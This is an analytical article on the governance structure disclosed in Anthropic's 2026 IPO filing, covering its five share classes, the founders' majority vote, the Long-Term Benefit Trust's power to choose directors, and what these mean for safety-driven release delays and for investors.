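The trustees could have influenced the decision about Mythos. According to Kahn, they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI risks. But any respected outsider can give advice, and Anthropic's executives themselves wanted to hold Mythos back. The Trust's legal power would matter if executives wanted to release a model and the trustees did not. Zico Kolter has testified that his safety committee at OpenAI formally asked for delays twice. No Anthropic trustee had given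 a comparable account by the time the company filed to go public.

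## Anthropic's IPO filing: five share classes and the founders' vote

When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it published many of the rules that critics had been asking to see since 2023, and changed some of them. The Trust kept its right to choose a majority of the directors, but the founders gained a majority of the general shareholder vote, and employees gained a separate vote on a few matters. People who buy shares on the Nasdaq can also vote, but they can change almost no outcomes while the founders agree.

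### Who holds what

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes while the company was private. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give them some to help insulate them from outside shareholders. A month later, Anthropic asked its investors to approve a share carrying 50.1% of the vote. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) traced the idea to Palantir, a data analytics company whose founders keep control in a similar way. The new charter includes the share, so enough investors must have agreed.

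Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Share of the general vote | Claim on profits | Special power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% in total | Yes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None | Yes | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | None | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% | No | None beyond its votes |
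| E | Employees other than the founders | None | No | Votes on "certain limited matters" |

The general vote covers whatever Anthropic puts to its stockholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Class N shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the number of voting shares on the market can grow, but they will still share the same 49.9%.

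Unlike Google's founders, who can lose control by selling too many of their ten-vote shares, Anthropic's founders can't lose control by selling stock. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of his or her stock and still keep a say over the Class F share. All seven have pledged to give away 80%. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Together they own a little under a tenth of the company, and after the gifts they would own about 2%.

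If Anthropic gave up $1 billion of profit for safety, the founders would therefore bear just under $100 million of the cost today, and about $20 million after the gifts. Like the founders of Ben & Jerry's, they can pursue a mission mostly at other shareholders' expense. They would still have reason to care about the rest of the cost, since much of it would fall on the causes that had received their shares. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At $83 a share, the fund has about $70 billion to give away, and that amount shrinks when the share price falls.

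Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. Ordinarily, neither company can vote on directors, and their influence comes from contracts instead. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic missed such a target because it held back a model for safety reasons, Google could put pressure on it without any votes.

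Less of that money is now left to withhold, because Google bought about $10 billion of Class N shares at the listing, providing half of the $20 billion in financing it still had promised. Zinner also cautions that such contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Electing a director the Trust does not choose

Suppose an activist fund nominates a candidate for one of the three seats that the general vote fills. She promises faster releases and wins 90% of the Class A votes. Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so she gets 0.9 × 49.9 = 44.9%. The founders cast their 50.1% for the sitting director, who wins with 55.1% because the remaining Class A votes add another 5% of the total.

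Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that Class A holders generally can't affect any shareholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote".

Seven founders decide by majority how to cast the 50.1%, so four of them are enough. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The Amodeis, who are brother and sister and both sit on the board, need only two of the others for a majority. Ben Mann has no say, although Anthropic was still calling him a co-founder in mid-October, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

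If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. In the example, the activist's candidate would then also receive 90% of the Class F votes and win easily. Such a deadlock is the main way public shareholders could decide an election while the Class F share exists.

Deadlocks will probably be rare, because when seven people vote yes or no, one side always has at least four votes. A deadlock would require an abstention, a departure that left an even number of voters, or a choice among several candidates. Even then, the founders would have considerable influence, because they own roughly a seventh of the Class A shares and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo.

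The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If only three founders are left, two of them can still control a majority of the general vote. After the share disappears, Class A holders alone would elect three directors, and the Trust would still elect four because its share has no expiration date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point.

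That point depends on seven people's careers and health, so it could be decades away, well past the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors favors. Dina reports that the founders may also name ranked successors in confidence. Investors may therefore not know who is next in line. If successors count toward the minimum of three, the Class F share could still exist after all seven founders have died. Lichtenberg's account of the rule refers to the founders themselves, which suggests that successors don't count.

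### Replacing a director the Trust elected

In the earlier example of a finished model with a serious safety problem, the Trust's four directors might vote to delay the release while the founders and the public both want it to go ahead. Even if the founders and the public combined every Class A and Class F vote, they could not remove any of the four directors, because that power belongs to the Trust.

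The founders could lobby the trustees, but the trustees still choose their own successors and only have to give the board's governance committee advance notice. The Trust is far better protected on this point than Danone's chief executive was, because no shareholder campaign can remove the directors it appoints.

Zinner found in the final prospectus that filling one of the Trust's four board seats requires an additional approval. Without that approval, the seat might stay empty, leaving the Trust with three of six directors, too few to pass anything over the others' objections. The Trust was in that position for months in 2026 after Jay Kreps resigned.

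The trustees also have to work through the directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in the S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise on a release and choose directors who share their view of it, but they can't stop it themselves.

Commentators disagree about whether the filing shows who has the power to pause a release. Sharma thought it did, but Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, was less sure. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board.

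Both may be right. Delaware law puts the board in charge by default, so four directors who learn of a dangerous model in time can vote to hold it back. But it is hard to ensure that they learn of it and that executives treat the release as the board's decision. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's trustees have no explicit right to halt a release.

### Ending the Trust

Shareholders can try to remove the Trust even if they cannot remove a Trust director. Before the listing, the founders needed other investors' votes to remove the Trust.

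According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust if they act together. If so, the termination power, which used to require investors' support, now belongs to the founders and employees.

The founders most likely cannot end the Trust with their 50.1% alone and also need the employees' consent. Other accounts of the employees' shares fit this reading. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes them as carrying a vote on specified protections.

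Who must agree to a change in the structure is clearer than how many of them must agree. On the cover page of the S-1, Anthropic says only that employees will vote on "certain limited matters", without listing those matters or the majorities required. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from various parties, possibly including the board.

How much say public shareholders have depends heavily on the majority required. If ending the Trust takes only a simple majority of the general vote plus the employees' consent, four founders can supply that majority, and public shareholders can neither start the process nor stop it. If it takes two-thirds of the general vote, the founders need another 16.6 percentage points, or a third of the Class A votes. They already own about a seventh of those votes, so public shareholders would have some power to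 refuse, though it would be spread among many holders.

The required share of employees matters just as much, because a popular chief executive might win the support of half the workforce but not 85%. Still, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023, enough to meet a 90% threshold.

OpenAI's crisis is the best guide to what this change could mean. Its chief executive and staff defeated the nonprofit board by threatening to leave, even though they had no legal right to vote on the matter. Anthropic's founders and staff do have that right, if Mowshowitz is correct. The Trust was already most vulnerable when it opposed the founders. The old rules at least required the founders to win over investors with different interests, but now they have to win over employees, whom management hires, promotes and can dismiss.

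Giving employees this role has some merit. They know more than investors do about what a model can do and what the tests showed, so they can better judge whether releasing it would be reckless. Many of them also joined Anthropic because of its mission. A founder who wanted to end the Trust in order to make a reckless release would have to persuade them.

Employees' Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but employees also own ordinary shares. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, which left most of them with a large stake in the share price.

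This also undercuts Fried and Reiter's claim that the termination power makes the Trust tolerable to investors, because public investors can't threaten the trustees with removal if the founders and employees hold that power. In Fried and Reiter's terms, the Trust is now almost fully insulated from investors but still exposed to the managers it is supposed to oversee.

The run-up to the listing therefore weakened the Trust in one respect. The founders wanted protection from future shareholders, and the shares that protect them also give them a large part of what they need to end the Trust. The argument about listings predicts that future shareholders would demand a weaker Trust, but there is no sign that they did.

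### What Anthropic tells buyers about its mission

A prospectus has to sell shares as well as warn buyers about risks. Anthropic says on the first page that its capital and governance structure is "novel" and that it must balance investors' financial interests against other interests. Mowshowitz titles one section of his commentary "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". He found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats making AI do what people intend as a mostly ordinary engineering problem.

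Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess its work from within, without waiting for its competitors. But Mowshowitz concludes that it would adopt the other "Pacing the Frontier" measures, which are meant to slow the development of the most capable models, only if the whole industry did. The February change to its safety policy followed the same reasoning. Share buyers who worry that Anthropic will slow down on its own will find some reassurance in this.

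He says that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Many people who worry about AI regard this as the most dangerous thing a developer could do, because each generation of models might improve the next faster than anyone can check the results. Trustees who wanted to restrain this work would be interfering with the plan that investors had paid for. Delaying a model by six months would lose the company six months of sales and might also delay the next model, which the first could have helped to build.

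The filing also covers political risk, which Mowshowitz discusses under headings that include "Why They Hate Us" and "Someone Might Sue or Regulate Anthropic". The mission can cause political trouble as well as prevent it. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes led to sanctions, and Axios suggested in June that such disputes could remind investors of the company's PBC status. A serious accident with a model would anger many more people, so even a board that cared only about money would have some reason to be careful.

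### Two complaints about the same filing

Ortutay reported for the Associated Press that the filing gives Anthropic "wiggle room", and the experts she consulted thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it was benefiting society. Social benefit is much harder to measure than profit, especially for a company whose leaders expect AI to cure diseases and spread prosperity, because almost any successful product can then count as a benefit to humanity. Sarah Kreps blamed "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe that their work is good for everyone.

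Mowshowitz's complaint is nearly the opposite of the one made by the experts in Ortutay's article. They fear that Anthropic will do less than it promises, while he thinks it is more willing to pay for safety than it admits to investors.

The two complaints can both be fair, because vague language helps a company defend opposite decisions. The founders can cite the duty to balance whether they hold back another model like Mythos or release one that they should have held back. The vagueness does little harm while the founders are cautious, but if they became less cautious, an outsider would have very little basis for challenging their decisions.

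Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the right accountability and incentives at "key junctures", when its choices would affect people far outside the company. Trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of the directors, so someone other than the investors judges how well the board has balanced its duties.

The arrangement is a reasonable answer to the fear that directors will favor shareholders, but a poor answer to the problem of measurement, because the trustees have no better way to measure than anyone else. It also depends on who the trustees are. Frazier called it "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also a gamble on the trustees' character. He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or might raise doubts about the trustees'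 independence.

Dario Amodei presented the mission and the business as compatible in Anthropic's video for prospective investors. He spoke of an "age of miracles" if things went well, and said that the company had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)). He may be right that the two are compatible in most decisions, but the Trust exists for those in which they conflict.

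### What a public shareholder can enforce

According to the argument about listings, people who buy shares on an exchange want disclosure, directors who answer to them and rights they can enforce. Buyers of Anthropic's shares got disclosure, but they control no board seats, and the rights they can most easily enforce concern the accuracy of what the company tells them.

The disclosure was a gain for anyone who had followed the Trust since 2023. Critics had been piecing together its powers from the charter and guessing at the rest. The company now faces legal liability if its account of those powers is materially misleading, a protection the public did not have under an unpublished agreement with private investors.

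Disclosure also protects Anthropic, because the more openly a company describes how its mission is guarded, the harder it is for investors to claim later that they were surprised. A shareholder who sues because a delayed model cost her money will have to explain why she ignored the warning that the company balances profit against other interests, and one who objects to the founders' control will have to explain why she bought shares after reading that her vote would generally make no difference.

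A shareholder who thinks that Anthropic has neglected safety gets much less from the filing. She can't vote the directors out, and general statements about responsible development are hard to prove false. The listing has made it easier for her to sue over the duty to balance, but it hasn't improved her chances of winning. Her most practical options are to complain in public or sell.

She might do better by helping the people who do have power. A trustee, journalist or regulator who reads in a quarterly report that Anthropic has cut spending on safety research can ask the directors about it. Such scrutiny is the most useful thing the listing does for the mission, but it depends on Anthropic reporting figures that bear on safety, which accounting rules do not require.

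### Investors' reactions and the share price

Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which analyzes private companies for investors, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and expected the S-1 to move it to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Its open questions included whether the Amodeis would get founder control and whether the Trust would keep its status. The Trust did keep its status, and the Amodeis got founder control, which they share with five other founders.

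Ortutay wrote that shareholders generally dislike arrangements that give the board more power than they have. Demand still pushed the price above the proposed range, and Anthropic allocated up to 20% of the shares to individual investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The investment bank Needham recommended the stock on the first day and set a target price of $150.

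The shares soon lost much of their early gain. They closed at $97.17 on 19 November, 17% above the offering price of $83. The next day they fell almost to the offering price before closing at $88.91, Zinner reports. On 27 November Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares at average prices of about $90 and $92, as Rao (2026) disclosed in *SEC Form 4*. Executives sell for many reasons, so the sale is better evidence of the share price than of his expectations. At those prices, people who bought in the IPO had gained 8% to 11%, while anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost nearly a fifth.

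These movements can't show whether investors discounted the shares because of the Trust or the founders' vote. The terms had been public for more than three weeks when trading began, and nobody can observe what the shares would sell for without them.

A rough check is to compare the company's value with its revenue before and after investors could read the terms. Mowshowitz's figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third.

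- In May, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or about 83 times second-quarter revenue.
- At the IPO it was worth $1.5 trillion. Without the roughly $117 billion of new money, that is $1.38 trillion, or about 82 times third-quarter revenue.

The ratio would probably have fallen if the founders' vote had alarmed investors, but it hardly moved. However, this check can't detect a discount already in the May price, and greater enthusiasm for AI could have hidden a new one.

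Revenue affects the share price. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic lost about 4% of its value on the news that revenue had grown by "only" 45% in the third quarter. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is $60 billion. The delayed model in the earlier example would cost $2.5 billion in each of two quarters, each time about 15% of third-quarter revenue, so a 10% fall in the share price is quite plausible.

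Anthropic could withstand such a fall for a while. The IPO proceeds and the $131 billion it held beforehand give it close to $250 billion, and $70.7 billion of its commitments come due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its board could therefore probably hold back a model in 2027 without asking investors for more money. Commitments in later years bring the total to roughly $900 billion, so Anthropic will have to keep increasing its revenue or raise more money.
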